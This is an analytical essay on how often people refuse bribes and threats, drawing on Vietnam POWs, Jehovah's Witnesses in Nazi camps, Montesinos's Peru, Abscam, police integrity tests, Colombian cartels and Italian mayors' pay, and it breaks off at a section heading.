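The prisoners had to get these rules past the guards, and their main method was a code that Carlyle Harris, an air force captain, remembered from survival school and introduced in the summer of 1965. The code arranges the alphabet, without K, in a grid of five rows and five columns. The men used C in place of K. To send a letter, a prisoner tapped the number of its row and then the number of its column. G is the second letter in the second row, so he tapped twice, paused, and tapped twice more. The men ended messages with GBU, for "God bless you".

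In 1967 the North Vietnamese opened a new block in which no two cells shared a wall. Stockdale recalled that his group there needed about ten minutes to make contact. They tapped on the floors and outer walls and listened through drinking cups. Prisoners on cleaning duty swept in code. Tanner once passed on about 5,000 words of Stockdale's instructions. Guards punished people for communicating, sometimes with torture, and shut the system down for a while, but the prisoners always restarted it.

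The code carried orders and also news of who had given in, which may have been just as important. Soon after his torture, Knutson found a note from another prisoner saying that their treatment had been fairly good. He concluded that the others must be men of iron who were hardly troubled by the ropes, and he felt guilty about having given in so easily. He had taken more punishment than any American in the northern prisons up to then. Rochester and Kiley report that many men felt less ashamed once they learned how widespread breaking was. The same news could have led some men to stop trying to resist, and the senior prisoners guarded against that by insisting that nobody give in without significant torture.

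Communist forces in Laos captured the navy pilot Charles Klusmann in June 1964 and kept him alone in a hut for two months, with no comrades to help him. They did not torture him, and they gave him a bed, a mosquito net and playing cards. His interrogator was patient. But Klusmann had dysentery, and he worried about his wife and father, who had both been seriously ill. After his captors told him that American radio had announced his death, he brooded about whether anyone at home knew he was alive. In the second month he signed a letter saying that he had been treated well, in return for a promise to post a letter to his wife. His captors then moved him in with about three dozen Laotian prisoners. Within weeks he had planned an escape with some of them, and he got away after 84 days as a prisoner.

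The timing suggests that company restored Klusmann's will to resist, although by then his dysentery had also eased and he had people to escape with. Isolation doesn't always weaken a prisoner's resistance. Robert Byron Fuller, a navy commander with two dislocated shoulders and several fractures, resisted under repeated torture and spent more than two years in solitary confinement. Klusmann's case shows that captors can get a statement from a lonely prisoner without inflicting pain, by learning what he wants most and offering him a little of it.

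Most of the Hanoi prisoners probably resisted better than most of those in Korea, but having a group was only one of their advantages. Of the 566 military prisoners who came home in 1973, 486 were commissioned officers, nearly all of them fliers. The navy men were 31 on average when captured, and most had been to college, while many of the prisoners in Korea were teenagers. The death rate in the Korean camps was also far higher, and a starving man may cooperate for food that a better-fed one would refuse. Nobody can tell from these two wars how much of the difference in resistance came from leadership and communication.

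The group also had less influence over its members when the pressure eased. After 1970 the North Vietnamese brought most of the prisoners together and largely stopped torturing them. Flynn could now run a full chain of command, yet some men resented the regulations more than they had during the worst years. Several officers allegedly made antiwar statements freely, in return for better treatment, and two of them ignored repeated orders to stop. The Navy and Marine Corps decided not to prosecute the two because they feared that courts would then also have to convict men who had made statements under torture.

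### From "bound" to "required"

Former prisoners later worked with the Pentagon to revise the Code. In 1977 the government changed the fifth article, so that a prisoner is "required to give" the four facts rather than "bound to give only" them. Carroll's *Stars and Stripes* article *POW Camps* quotes Mike McGrath, a naval aviator whom the North Vietnamese severely tortured, as saying that "the word 'bound' means you're going to die". He took "required" to mean giving as little as you can.

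Removing "only" may matter more than changing the verb, because it turned the four facts from the most a prisoner could give into the least he must give. Giving a fifth fact used to break the rule. Now any further questions fall under the duty to evade them "to the utmost of my ability," so a prisoner who answers under torture can still be following the Code, which is what Stafford needed to know on his fourth day in Hanoi.

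Moakley had thought the original wording could stay, because the Code was already meant to be flexible and the Army's mistake was to teach it rigidly. Moakley thought soldiers needed to hear how former prisoners had coped with torture, loneliness and propaganda, and to learn the tap code. Moakley was probably right that training matters more than wording, since few people under torture will think about the Code's exact words. But the two are hard to separate, because instructors are likely to teach the Code as written.

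More forgiving wording can help potential captors, because if they learn that prisoners are allowed to yield after significant torture, they know how much to apply. This made little difference in Hanoi, where the North Vietnamese had already found out that torture worked. It could matter more when a threatener is still deciding whether to make an attempt and needs only one success. Publicly allowing people to give way under enough pressure raises *p*, and keeping the rule secret prevents this only until someone leaks it.

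### Jehovah's Witnesses in Nazi camps

The North Vietnamese also offered some prisoners early release, but the Code forbade accepting special favours. Douglas Hegdahl, a young sailor who had fallen off his ship, accepted only because his senior officer ordered him to. He had memorised the names of many other prisoners, and the group decided that getting those names to Washington was worth giving up his refusal.

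Jehovah's Witnesses refused military service, among other things, and the Nazis treated them as enemies of the state. Witnesses held in concentration camps could seek release by signing a printed declaration in which they renounced their faith and promised to defend the country in war. The usual text also required signers to report other Witnesses to the police.

About 10,000 Jehovah's Witnesses were imprisoned, and between 2,500 and 5,000 died in the camps from abuse and malnutrition, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Attempts to Force Jehovah's Witnesses to Renounce Their Faith*. Some prisoners signed a declaration renouncing their faith, but most did not. Nobody knows how many signed in total, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes in its discussion of the declaration. "Most" could mean 55% or 99%, which would support very different conclusions about how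 well people keep such refusals.

Even a count taken in the camps could overstate the refusal rate, because Witnesses who signed early might already have gone home. If 30 out of 100 had signed and left, and the other 70 were still refusing, the count would give a rate of 100% instead of 70%.

In September 1939 Sachsenhausen held about 600 Witnesses, including August Dickmann, who refused to join the army. According to Watchtower Online Library's *The Holocaust*, the commandant asked Himmler for permission to execute Dickmann in front of all the inmates because he was convinced that many of the other Witnesses would then renounce their faith. The SS shot Dickmann, and survivors later said that nobody signed the declaration as a result. These accounts come from the Witnesses' own publications, which have an interest in remembering martyrs. If they are accurate, they show remarkable resolve,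 but among people who had probably already turned down the declaration.

The Witnesses had a group behind them too. In *Lecture by Detlef Garbe*, from the Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site, the historian explained that they were the only religious or ideological community with its own prisoner category. Each wore a purple triangle, which must have made it easier for them to find one another. They met in secret to pray and looked for converts among the other inmates. At Dachau the SS beat and mocked them and put them in the punishment company. Harsh treatment that singles out a group may strengthen it, because everyone can see who is suffering for the same cause.

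They also had reason to distrust the offer of freedom, which would have made it a weaker bribe. The SS often harassed people more after they had signed than before, according to the 1974 Yearbook of Jehovah's Witnesses' *Part 2—Germany* (1974). This again is the Witnesses' own account, and the story would have helped discourage waverers from signing. But it fits the pattern among the Iraqi opponents of Saddam Hussein, who refused partly because they expected no relief from giving in.

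### Refusing to sign and keeping a secret

Refusing to sign a declaration may be easier than keeping a secret. One reason is that signing is a single act, while a prisoner protecting information faces a long series of small questions, many of which seem harmless. Interrogators in Korea had prisoners write short autobiographies, then used any discrepancy to accuse them of lying and demand more. A sleepless prisoner may also let slip an address without noticing, whereas a Witness with the declaration in front of him knew exactly which act would break his promise and could not do it by accident.

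Other people can also see whether someone has signed. A Witness who gave in would have had to explain himself to the people he prayed with, or leave them behind in the camp. A prisoner who gives an interrogator a name may be able to hide it from his comrades forever. The Witness therefore feared shame more, and he also had more support, because his friends knew what he was being asked to do and could encourage him to refuse.

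The Korean figures fit this explanation. About half of the men under duress refused to sign germ warfare confessions, while only a handful of prisoners kept silent under military interrogation. The comparison is rough, because even a trivial answer counted as breaking silence and the two groups faced different treatment. The Vietnam figures count against the explanation, because most of the prisoners in Hanoi eventually signed or recorded statements, which are visible acts. Guards propped a pen between Denton's dislocated fingers and made him write a confession.

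The difference may lie in what the captors could gain from an unwilling signature. North Vietnam could use a half-conscious pilot's confession as propaganda, at least until someone abroad noticed his condition. The SS presumably wanted Witnesses to give up their faith and fight for Germany, and a signature from a man who still believed would not have achieved that. Torture is more useful for forcing a single act, such as a bank transfer or a spoken password, than for securing cooperation that must continue after the pain stops.

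## Officials offered money in Peru and in undercover operations

Bribes are well suited to securing ongoing cooperation, because the briber can pay every month and stop when the cooperation stops. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's national intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, controlled much of the country this way. He paid judges, legislators and television owners to do what the government wanted, made them sign receipts, and filmed many of the meetings.

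McMillan and Zoido, in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), used receipts, films and later testimony to work out what Montesinos paid. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

| Who was paid | Usual monthly bribe |
|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000, or two to three times their salary |
| Politicians | $5,000–$20,000, against official pay of about $4,500 plus expenses |
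| Owners of Channel 2 | $500,000 |
| Owners of Channel 4, the most watched channel | $1.5 million |

The figures for judges are the least certain, because McMillan and Zoido had to guess that the receipts were for monthly payments. Montesinos also bribed people with favours. One judge on the elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an American education for his daughter. One congressman switched parties in return for help with the courts, apparently without receiving any cash.

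### What the prices measure

Montesinos paid the owners of Channel 4 about a hundred times as much as he paid a typical congressman. McMillan and Zoido think the difference came mainly from how many people he needed, so it doesn't show that the owners were a hundred times harder to corrupt. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more votes for a majority. If one opposition member asked for too much, Montesinos could turn to another. Three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to win a case, and in the lower courts he could sometimes steer a case to a friendly judge.

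Montesinos needed all of the widely watched television channels, because a single one could broadcast a story that ruined him. Each owner could therefore hold out for a share of what control was worth to him. McMillan and Zoido also argue that control of television was worth more than control of the courts or Congress, because television could show millions of people the same evidence and so help them act together against the government.

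A briber who needs ten votes looks for ten congressmen who will sell theirs for a low monthly payment, and he learns little about the rest. Suppose 20 of the 69 opposition members would have sold their votes for $20,000 a month or less and the other 49 would have refused any sum. Montesinos could have bought the same people at the same prices if the other 49 had also been for sale.

Montesinos bought 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress. Twelve changed parties, and five stayed in theirs as informants. The refusal rate could be anywhere from zero, if he approached only those 17, to 75%, if he approached all 69 and 52 refused. McMillan told American RadioWorks' *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe* that "almost everyone who's important is bribed", but that describes television much better than the opposition in Congress.

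Montesinos also paid five members of Congress from Fujimori's own party $20,000 a month each, more than he paid some of the opponents who switched sides. The allies presumably had less to betray, which is another reason to doubt that the size of a bribe measures someone's principles.

### Who refused in Peru

Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, told a reporter that he had turned down an offer of $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. Six months later, in 1997, the Interior Ministry took away his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not legally own a television channel, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. They later sold the channel's news coverage for $500,000 a month.

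Ivcher's removal also makes refusal look rarer than it was. By 2000 Montesinos had bribed the owners of all five private broadcast channels and one cable service, so counting only those owners gives a refusal rate of zero. Adding Ivcher makes it one in seven, or 14%. A briber who can replace the people who refuse will eventually be left with only people who accepted, and a count taken then will miss the refusals.

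The later owners had also seen what happened to Ivcher. Montesinos generally avoided violence against prominent people, and he rejected a subordinate's suggestion of death threats against Ivcher. But an owner who refused after 1997 could expect to lose his company, and many of the channels were heavily in debt. Some owners may therefore have taken the money more from fear of ruin than from a desire for wealth, so even the Peruvian cases don't completely isolate the effect of money.

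Montesinos never bought the newspaper *El Comercio* or its small cable station, Channel N. McMillan and Zoido suggest that the family behind them may have valued its reputation too highly to sell, and the paper was financially healthy. But Montesinos said on film that he didn't care about a newspaper with a print run of 80,000, so he may never have made the family an offer to refuse. The honest judges may not have received offers either, because he could often avoid them by sending cases elsewhere.

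### How the recordings worked as blackmail

A judge who turns down a first bribe keeps his salary and reputation, but once he has taken money on film, refusing the next request could send him to prison. The second request is therefore also a threat, even if the briber politely offers more money. Montesinos told some of the people he paid that he was recording them.

The congressmen who switched sides also signed a "commitment of honour". One of these documents committed the signer in advance to take instructions directly from whoever held it. A court probably would not have enforced it, but publication would have ended the signer's career.

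The bribery films were flawed as blackmail because they showed Montesinos committing a crime too. McMillan and Zoido think he could use them against the people he had bribed only if everything was already collapsing. His agents also hid cameras in a brothel, and he reportedly used those films, which did not have this drawback, to blackmail military officers.

Montesinos's system of bribes collapsed in September 2000, when two opposition congressmen made public a film of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change parties. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the film from his office. One of the two congressmen was Luis Iberico, a journalist whom Channel 9 had earlier fired in return for $50,000 from Montesinos. Montesinos warned the television owners that if he was ruined, they would be too. Channel N showed the film repeatedly anyway, and the channels he had bought soon did the same. His threat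 had little effect, perhaps because the owners no longer expected silence to protect them.

An organisation could weaken this kind of hold by promising lenient treatment to anyone who quickly reports having taken a bribe. The person would then have a way out before the second request. But the promise would also make taking the first bribe less frightening, so more people might do it.

### Abscam

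From 1978 to 1980, in an operation known as Abscam, FBI agents offered bribes to American officials on behalf of a fictitious wealthy Arab sheik. Montesinos's receipts recorded only the people who accepted, but the FBI's cameras could also record refusals. Abscam therefore gives a better count of how many people refused, though only for a few members of Congress.

The catalogue record for the FBI's Abscam file lists the convictions of one senator, six congressmen and several other officials. A judge threw out the conviction of one of the six, Richard Kelly, ruling that the FBI had entrapped him, but an appeals court restored it. Agents had filmed Kelly taking $25,000, according to Time's *The FBI Stings Congress*. Two of the others each took $50,000 on film, most of a year's congressional salary.

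Senator Larry Pressler of South Dakota refused. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, he went to a house in Washington at a neighbour's request and met the agents there. When they began to discuss contributing to his campaign in exchange for help with the sheik's immigration, he said that "it would not be proper" and left. Time reported that he was uncomfortable when people called him a hero for turning down a bribe.

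Congressman John Murtha is harder to classify because he refused a bribe in a way that would have given a briber good reason to try again. He turned down $50,000, saying that he was not interested "at this point" and might take money after working with the agents for a while. The American Spectator's *Murtha and the FBI* recounts that he later told reporters he did not think he had been offered any money. Prosecutors did not indict him, and he testified against two colleagues.

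Of these nine members of Congress, seven gave in, one refused, and one, Murtha, put off the decision. The refusal rate is 11%, or 22% if Murtha counts as refusing.

The refusal rate for all the officials involved is much less certain. *Abscam operation revealed* reports that the FBI targeted 31 public officials, but not all of them necessarily received an offer. At least eight took something, including the mayor of Camden, New Jersey. Assuming all 31 received offers, the rate would be 74% if only those eight accepted and 3% if only Pressler refused. The true maximum is below 74%, because juries convicted other local officials too.

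### How Abscam found its targets

The mayor, Angelo Errichetti, was the agents' first target. According to Time, he asked for $400,000 to help with the sheik's investments and took $25,000 in advance. Time also reported that a middleman, Howard Criden, brought in several of the congressmen and expected the sheik to reward him generously. Criden therefore had a reason to look for politicians who would accept a bribe.

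Suppose one legislator in ten would take a bribe, and a middleman is eight times as likely to bring in a corrupt legislator as an honest one. Among 100 legislators, the 10 corrupt ones would have a combined weight of 80 and the 90 honest ones a combined weight of 90. About 47% of the legislators he brought in would then accept a bribe and 53% would refuse, compared with a refusal rate of 90% among all legislators.

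A middleman can also distort the count in the other direction by exaggerating his influence and bringing in an honest politician who doesn't know what the middleman has promised on his behalf. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Undercover Operations Act* (1984), Senator Charles Mathias warned that corrupt informants are always tempted to twist an operation to their own ends. Senator Patrick Leahy wanted tighter standards for choosing targets. They were mainly concerned with fairness to the people investigated, but choosing targets at random would also have made the refusal rate more informative.

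Pressler came to the agents through a neighbour, so he may have been more typical of senators than the politicians Criden chose, although one case can't show that typical senators would have refused. The seven members of Congress who accepted offers in Abscam were 1.3% of all 535. At least that share would have taken such an offer, but Abscam provides no useful maximum.

### Police integrity tests

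Police forces can avoid middlemen by staging a temptation and watching what officers do. These integrity tests can be random, where the testers test whichever officer happens to respond, or targeted, where they choose an officer they already suspect.

In the simplest tests, people handed police officers "found" wallets containing money. *Az integritás próbája* (Klotz, 2017), a Hungarian study of integrity testing, describes two such experiments done for ABC News. In Miami in the 1970s, 9 of 31 officers kept the money and lost their jobs. In 2001, testers gave wallets to 20 officers in New York and 20 in Los Angeles, and all 40 returned everything.

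| Test | Choice of officers | Number of tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami wallets, 1970s | No known suspicion | 31 | 71% |
| New York and Los Angeles wallets, 2001 | No known suspicion | 40 | 100% |
| Czech police and other services, over five years | Targeted | 183 | 88% |
| New York police, around 2003 | Random and targeted | About 1,000 a year | About 95% |

Klotz treats the perfect score in 2001 as a sign that reform had worked in New York. But the earlier test was in Miami, so it can't show how much New York had changed. Forty officers are also too few to prove that hardly anyone would steal. Even if 7% of officers would have kept the money, a test of 40 would find only honest ones about one time in twenty.

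The officers may also have guessed it was a test. Charles Campisi, who ran the New York police department's Internal Affairs Bureau, warned against handing an officer a lost wallet full of money because most officers would quickly become suspicious (Newham, 2003, *Preventing Police Corruption*). He preferred less obvious tests, such as leaving an officer to list the contents of a crashed car, with money inside and a hidden camera running.

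Campisi's bureau ran about 1,000 tests a year. Officers broke the law in 12 or 13 of them, and another 29 to 37 exposed breaches of regulations or failures of supervision. About 99% of the tests found no crime, and about 95% found no failure of any kind. These figures include both random and targeted tests, so officers in general may do better than the totals suggest.

The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) found that the random tests had become so routine that officers might recognise them. If so, officers could do worse in real situations than in the tests. The report also noted that testers often placed random tests where they already suspected a problem, which would push the pass rate down.

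The bureau wanted officers to think that any encounter might be a test. In one survey, officers guessed that it ran about 6,000 tests a year, six times the real number. An officer who hands in the money may be honest, or may think he is being filmed. The difference hardly matters to a police chief as long as the money comes back, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the same officer would do if a briber could convince him that nobody would ever find out.

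Most of the tests Campisi described also involve theft, and an officer can pass those without refusing anyone. Under New York's rules, testers may create an opportunity for crime but may not entice or coerce an officer into it. A real briber can come back with twice as much money or mention that he knows about the officer's debts.

### Whether larger offers bought more people

Montesinos described a congressman who rejected five thousand a month, complaining that he would spend it in a week, and asked for twenty thousand. Montesinos agreed. A larger offer can therefore win over someone who turned down a smaller one, but this man was haggling and may never have meant to refuse.

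Bribes in Peru varied mostly with the target's power. The highest-paid member of Congress, who got $50,000 a month, was married to the mayor of a large city and had bargained for three weeks. Montesinos fitted his offers to the person and left few records of failed ones, so nobody can use his payments to measure how the refusal rate changes as the bribe grows. The Abscam payments to congressmen don't allow this either, because most were for the same $50,000. Measuring the effect of a bribe's size requires offering different sums to comparable people, as some experiments do.

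Offers in the millions are rarer still. Channel 4's owners signed a contract for $9 million over six months, and Channel 2's new owners signed one for $3 million. Ivcher says he refused $19 million. These people owned valuable businesses, so a million dollars meant less to them than it would to a judge earning a few thousand a month. Their choices are a poor guide to how a salaried official would respond to an offer large enough to support his family for life.

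The number of people a briber needs may matter as much as the sum he offers. Suppose each of five guards has a 90% chance of refusing a bribe, independently of the others. If any one of them can open the door, the chance that at least one accepts is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If all five must agree, the chance that they all accept is one in 100,000. The guards' decisions are unlikely to be fully independent, since they may share a grievance or learn that a colleague has already accepted. Requiring all five to agree also does not protect the door if the briber can have a guard who refuses replaced, as Montesinos did with Ivcher.

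## Officials offered a bribe or a bullet

Montesinos took Ivcher's television channel but rejected a proposal to threaten his life. Pablo Escobar, who led Colombia's Medellín drug cartel until his death in 1993, combined bribes with death threats. His organisation offered officials *plata o plomo*, Spanish for "silver or lead", meaning they could take its money or be killed. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) reports that Colombian judges and others working against the drug trade often received this message in their first week in office.

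### What happened to judges who refused

In April 1984 the cartel's gunmen murdered Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, the justice minister, who had publicly accused Escobar of drug trafficking. Judge Tulio Manuel Castro Gil charged Escobar over the murder, and gunmen killed him in July 1985. In 1988 another judge, Consuelo Sánchez Durán, charged Escobar over the murder of a newspaper editor despite threats to her life, then left for a diplomatic post in the United States. In August 1989 gunmen killed Carlos Valencia, an appeal judge in Bogotá who had upheld charges in that case. Lara Bonilla's successor, Enrique Parejo, also went abroad, as ambassador to Hungary, but a gunman shot and wounded him there in 1987.

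Sánchez and Valencia both refused knowing what had happened to Castro, so some people do refuse when the danger is obvious. It is much less clear how many did. Dal Bó and colleagues cite International Commission of Jurists figures showing that 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges (36%) had received death threats, while an association of judicial employees put the share at about half. When court staff went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars instead of higher pay. Nobody counted how many of the 1,600 judges gave way. A frightened judge could lose a file or find the evidence insufficient, and it would look like ordinary court business.

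In June 2002 the FARC, a guerrilla group that profited from the drug trade, threatened to kidnap or kill 463 of Colombia's 1,098 mayors unless they resigned. Two months later two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned, which means about 52% had refused. That share probably fell later, since two months is a short time to live under such a threat. Some of the mayors who kept their titles may also have stopped doing anything the guerrillas disliked.

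Even if both dead mayors were among the 241 who had not resigned, the guerrillas had killed fewer than 1% of those who defied them. The other mayors could not have known beforehand that so few would be killed. A group that has to carry out its threat only twice can frighten nearly half of its targets into resigning with little effort.

### Faceless courts and the ban on extradition

From 1991, Colombia tried to protect the judges in its special courts for drug trafficking and terrorism by keeping their names secret. These "faceless" judges sat behind one-way glass, spoke through devices that distorted their voices, and signed rulings with a code. Prosecutors and some witnesses could stay anonymous too.

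The secret was hard to keep, because clerks, police officers and bodyguards all had to know part of it. In September 1992 gunmen in Medellín killed Myriam Rocío Vélez, a faceless judge who was handling a case against Escobar. Anonymity also made trials less fair, because defendants couldn't challenge witnesses they couldn't identify or find out whether the judge had a grudge against them. It also made judges who had taken bribes somewhat harder to catch, because fewer people knew whom to watch. Colombia abolished the system in 1999.

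Escobar also wanted to change the law itself. Traffickers feared extradition to the United States, where judges would be much harder to bribe or frighten. Lessing (2012), in *Violent Corruption and Violent Lobbying*, distinguishes violent lobbying, which pressures political leaders to change the law for everyone, from violent corruption, which pressures the people who enforce a law to enforce it less or take a smaller bribe for looking away.

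Traffickers campaigned against extradition for about seven years. In November 1985, while Colombia's Supreme Court was considering the extradition treaty, guerrillas seized its building, and nearly half of its judges died in the siege. People still dispute whether Escobar paid for the attack. A year later the court struck down the law that approved the treaty, on the ground that an acting president had signed it. Extraditions resumed by decree in 1989, after gunmen killed the presidential candidate Luis Carlos Galán. Escobar's side responded with bombings, and in 1990 kidnapped journalists and members of prominent families. President Gaviria then promised not to extradite traffickers who surrendered and confessed. In June 1991 the assembly writing a new constitution voted 51 to 13 to ban the extradition of Colombians by birth. Escobar surrendered the same day. Colombia lifted the ban in 1997.

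The 51 to 13 vote doesn't show how many delegates gave in. Many Colombians had always thought it humiliating to send citizens to a foreign court, and a delegate could hold that view without fearing anyone. Others probably voted to stop the bombing, and so yielded to a threat even if nobody had threatened them personally. Several judges had died for refusing to drop a case against one man, and the state then gave that man and his allies the law they wanted.

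### How a threat makes a bribe cheaper

Dal Bó and colleagues built a model of an official who faces both kinds of pressure. She earns a wage *w*. A criminal group offers her a bribe *b* for a favour and threatens a punishment *p* if she refuses. Doing the favour has a cost *c* for her, which could be a guilty conscience, the trouble of keeping it secret, or the risk of getting caught. She accepts when

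*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*.

The wage appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *b* ≥ *c* − *p*. She gives way when the bribe plus the punishment she avoids at least equals the cost of taking the bribe.

If that cost is 100, the group must pay her a bribe of 100 without a threat, but only 30 with a threat worth 70. The table also shows how well off she ends up if her wage is 200.

| Threat | Bribe needed | What the post is worth to her |
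|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 40 | 60 | 160 |
| 70 | 30 | 130 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The official in the third row accepted a bribe of 30, but she would have turned down 99 from a briber who could not hurt her. An investigator who saw only the payment might wrongly conclude that she was cheap to corrupt.

In the model, the official is certain that the group will carry out its threat. If she thought there was only a 50% chance, a punishment of 70 would count as 35 and the necessary bribe would rise to 65. A cartel with a reputation for killing people can therefore pay smaller bribes.

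The group also pays for a bribe when an official accepts and for an attack when she refuses. Suppose it approaches 100 officials, using the threat of 70. If 90 accept, it saves 70 on each of them, or 6,300, and has to attack ten people, so the threat is worth making if each attack costs less than 630. If only ten accept, it saves 700 and has to attack 90 people, so each attack would have to cost less than about 8. Officials can therefore make threats too expensive if most of them refuse, but an official who refuses alone gets little protection from this.

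That protection is weaker if the group benefits from the attack itself. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that killing or driving out a stubborn official may bring in a more helpful successor. An attack may also frighten the next 100 officials, which would make it worthwhile for the group even when refusals are common.

The model assumes that some share of officials will not or cannot take the deal, perhaps because they are incorruptible or because a superior is watching, so it can't be used to estimate how common such officials are. Everyone else accepts, because the group knows what it would take to persuade each person and offers exactly that. Real criminals have to guess, and a group that underestimates how much refusing matters to someone will meet more refusals than the model predicts.

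### Why threats keep able people out of office

The last column of the table affects who applies for the job. People in the model apply for a public post only if it is worth at least as much to them as they could earn elsewhere, and the state hires the most able applicant. With bribes alone, the post is worth 200 whether or not criminals are active, because accepting the bribe of 100 also costs the official 100. Someone who could earn 180 in business would apply. A threat of 70 lowers the post's value to 130, so she stays in business.

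An honest candidate who refuses keeps her wage of 200 but suffers a punishment of 70, which also leaves her with 130. Only people with worse alternatives still apply. In practice, some of them may also expect to get along with the criminals, which would lower the refusal rate further, but the model doesn't include this effect.

The government could raise the wage to 270 to get its able candidate back. Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that this would be very expensive when the threat is death, and that making officials harder to hurt may be cheaper. The punishments they consider also include lawsuits and smear campaigns. Immunity from prosecution protects officials from malicious lawsuits, but it also makes taking bribes safer. In their model, immunity reduces corruption only where the courts are weak, since such courts do little to catch corrupt officials anyway.

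### Why a crackdown can raise violence

A government might respond to all this by sending in the army. Lessing argues that where the police are corrupt, a crackdown can make things worse. Suppose an officer can seize 20% of a shipment worth $1 million. Traffickers would pay her up to $200,000 to look away. If a crackdown enables her to seize half, they would pay up to $500,000, so she can demand a larger bribe. The traffickers can pay, hide their goods better, or buy guns and make enforcing the law dangerous for her. Guns lower the bribe she can demand, as threats do in the table, but sometimes the two sides fail to agree and people get shot.

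In Lessing's model, this happens only if the police fear the cartel more than they fear punishment for taking bribes, and the government cracks down equally hard on peaceful and violent cartels. A cartel that will face the army whatever it does has little to lose by shooting at officials. If the government saves its harshest measures for cartels that use violence, hiding becomes the better choice. Some traffickers prefer hiding anyway. *Bribes and bullets* (Lessing 2016) quotes a saying of Escobar's rivals in Cali: "We don't kill judges, we buy them".

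Lessing's main evidence is a comparison of Mexico with Rio de Janeiro. In December 2006 Mexico's President Calderón sent the army against all the cartels without distinction. Drug violence had been killing about 2,000 people a year, and in 2011 it killed over 16,000. In 2008 Rio's government began announcing its occupations of slums in advance and put reducing violence ahead of seizing drugs. Killings by police in armed confrontations fell from an average of 1,000 a year to 525 in 2011.

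Most of the Mexican dead were traffickers killed by other traffickers, so the total is a poor measure of pressure on officials. But Lessing also reports thousands of attacks on soldiers and the murders of dozens of mayors and candidates for governor. Rio's improvement didn't last, and police in the state killed about 1,800 people in 2019. This makes the comparison less convincing than it looked in 2012, but it doesn't refute the theory, because Rio also abandoned much of the policy.

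If Lessing is right, cartels may have murdered some policemen for asking for too much money or taking it from a rival cartel, rather than for refusing a bribe. Counting every murdered official as someone who refused would make refusing look more common than it was.

### Better-paid mayors in Italy

The wage cancels out of the basic model because the official keeps it whatever she does. In an extension, Dal Bó and colleagues let an official who is caught lose both her wage and the bribe. Leaving out immunity and false accusations, suppose she has a chance *q* of getting caught and a guilty conscience costs her *m*. She then accepts when

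(1 − *q*) × (*w* + *b*) − *m* ≥ *w* − *p*.

A higher wage gives an official more to lose, so a group trying to corrupt her must offer a larger bribe or threaten a worse punishment. Better pay might therefore make officials more honest and also put them in more danger.

*Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) tested this with Italian mayors, whose pay depends on the size of their town. A mayor with just over 5,000 residents earned €2,511 a month, €558 (28.6%) more than a mayor with just under 5,000. Monthly pay for the other members of the municipal cabinet rose from about €391 to €1,256 at the same threshold. A town of 5,050 people should otherwise be much like a town of 4,950, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the pay. The main comparison, a regression discontinuity design, used about 1,100 towns, mostly within 1,400 residents of the threshold.

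Avviso Pubblico, an Italian organisation, collected news reports of attacks on officials, including 2,464 attacks by criminals from 2014 to 2020. *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, reports that cabinets just above the threshold were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer at least one attack. The spread of the data implies that about 5% of cabinets just below the threshold suffered one, so the higher pay seems to have more than doubled the risk.

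A few other rules changed at 5,000 residents, including how experienced a town's auditors had to be, but Pulejo and Querubín found little sign that these explained the result. Town councillors, who got no raise at the threshold, were not attacked more often above it. The pay explanation fits less well for cabinet members other than the mayor. They got a much larger percentage raise than mayors did, but attacks on them rose by only about two points, which could easily be chance. Criminals may care mainly about the mayor, who has more power over contracts.

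### Whether better-paid officials refuse more

Nobody recorded the offers these mayors received, so the study has no refusal rate. Its evidence that they refused more comes from half a million public contracts. Italian towns face stricter rules for contracts above €40,000, €150,000 and €200,000, and a town that wants to favour a particular firm can price a job just below one of these limits. Towns with better-paid cabinets did this less. They also invited roughly a fifth more firms to bid, and the winners subcontracted less of the work; subcontracting is a common way for mafia firms to get paid. All three differences appeared in public works, where mafia firms mostly operate, but none showed up clearly in contracts for goods and services.

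The sums make this plausible. A typical bribe in Italian public contracts was €2,000 to €3,000. Over a five-year term, the extra €558 a month comes to €33,480. A mayor who thought he had a 10% chance of being caught at the start of his term and losing all of that extra pay would expect to lose about €3,350, slightly more than the bribe.

The raise probably changed how mayors behaved in office, rather than attracting more honest people to the job. Mayors on either side of the threshold were similar in age, education and most other respects, and towns that kept the same mayor improved only after the raise took effect. So the evidence that these officials refused more bribes is fairly good.

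The evidence that mayors withstood the attacks that followed is much weaker. Criminals may have turned to threats because bribes had become more expensive, and some of those threats may have worked. Pulejo and Querubín (2025) report that the effects of higher pay subside after three years. The attacks may have gradually worn the mayors down, or the mayors may have got used to the money.

The danger was also small by Colombian standards. Nearly half of the 2,464 incidents were threats, most of the rest damaged property, and only one person died in seven years. Even mayors who faced the mafia usually risked something like a burnt car when they refused a bribe. A raise of €558 a month might make mayors more willing to take that risk without making them more willing to risk death.

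Like Escobar's first-week message, mafia violence often comes early in an official's term. Daniele reports in *mafia only threatens during election cycles* that mafias use violence especially against new mayors in their first month. Criminals who make their demands early can influence more of the term, and they reach an official before she has settled in or learned which colleagues she can trust.

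### Carlos Manzo and other murdered mayors

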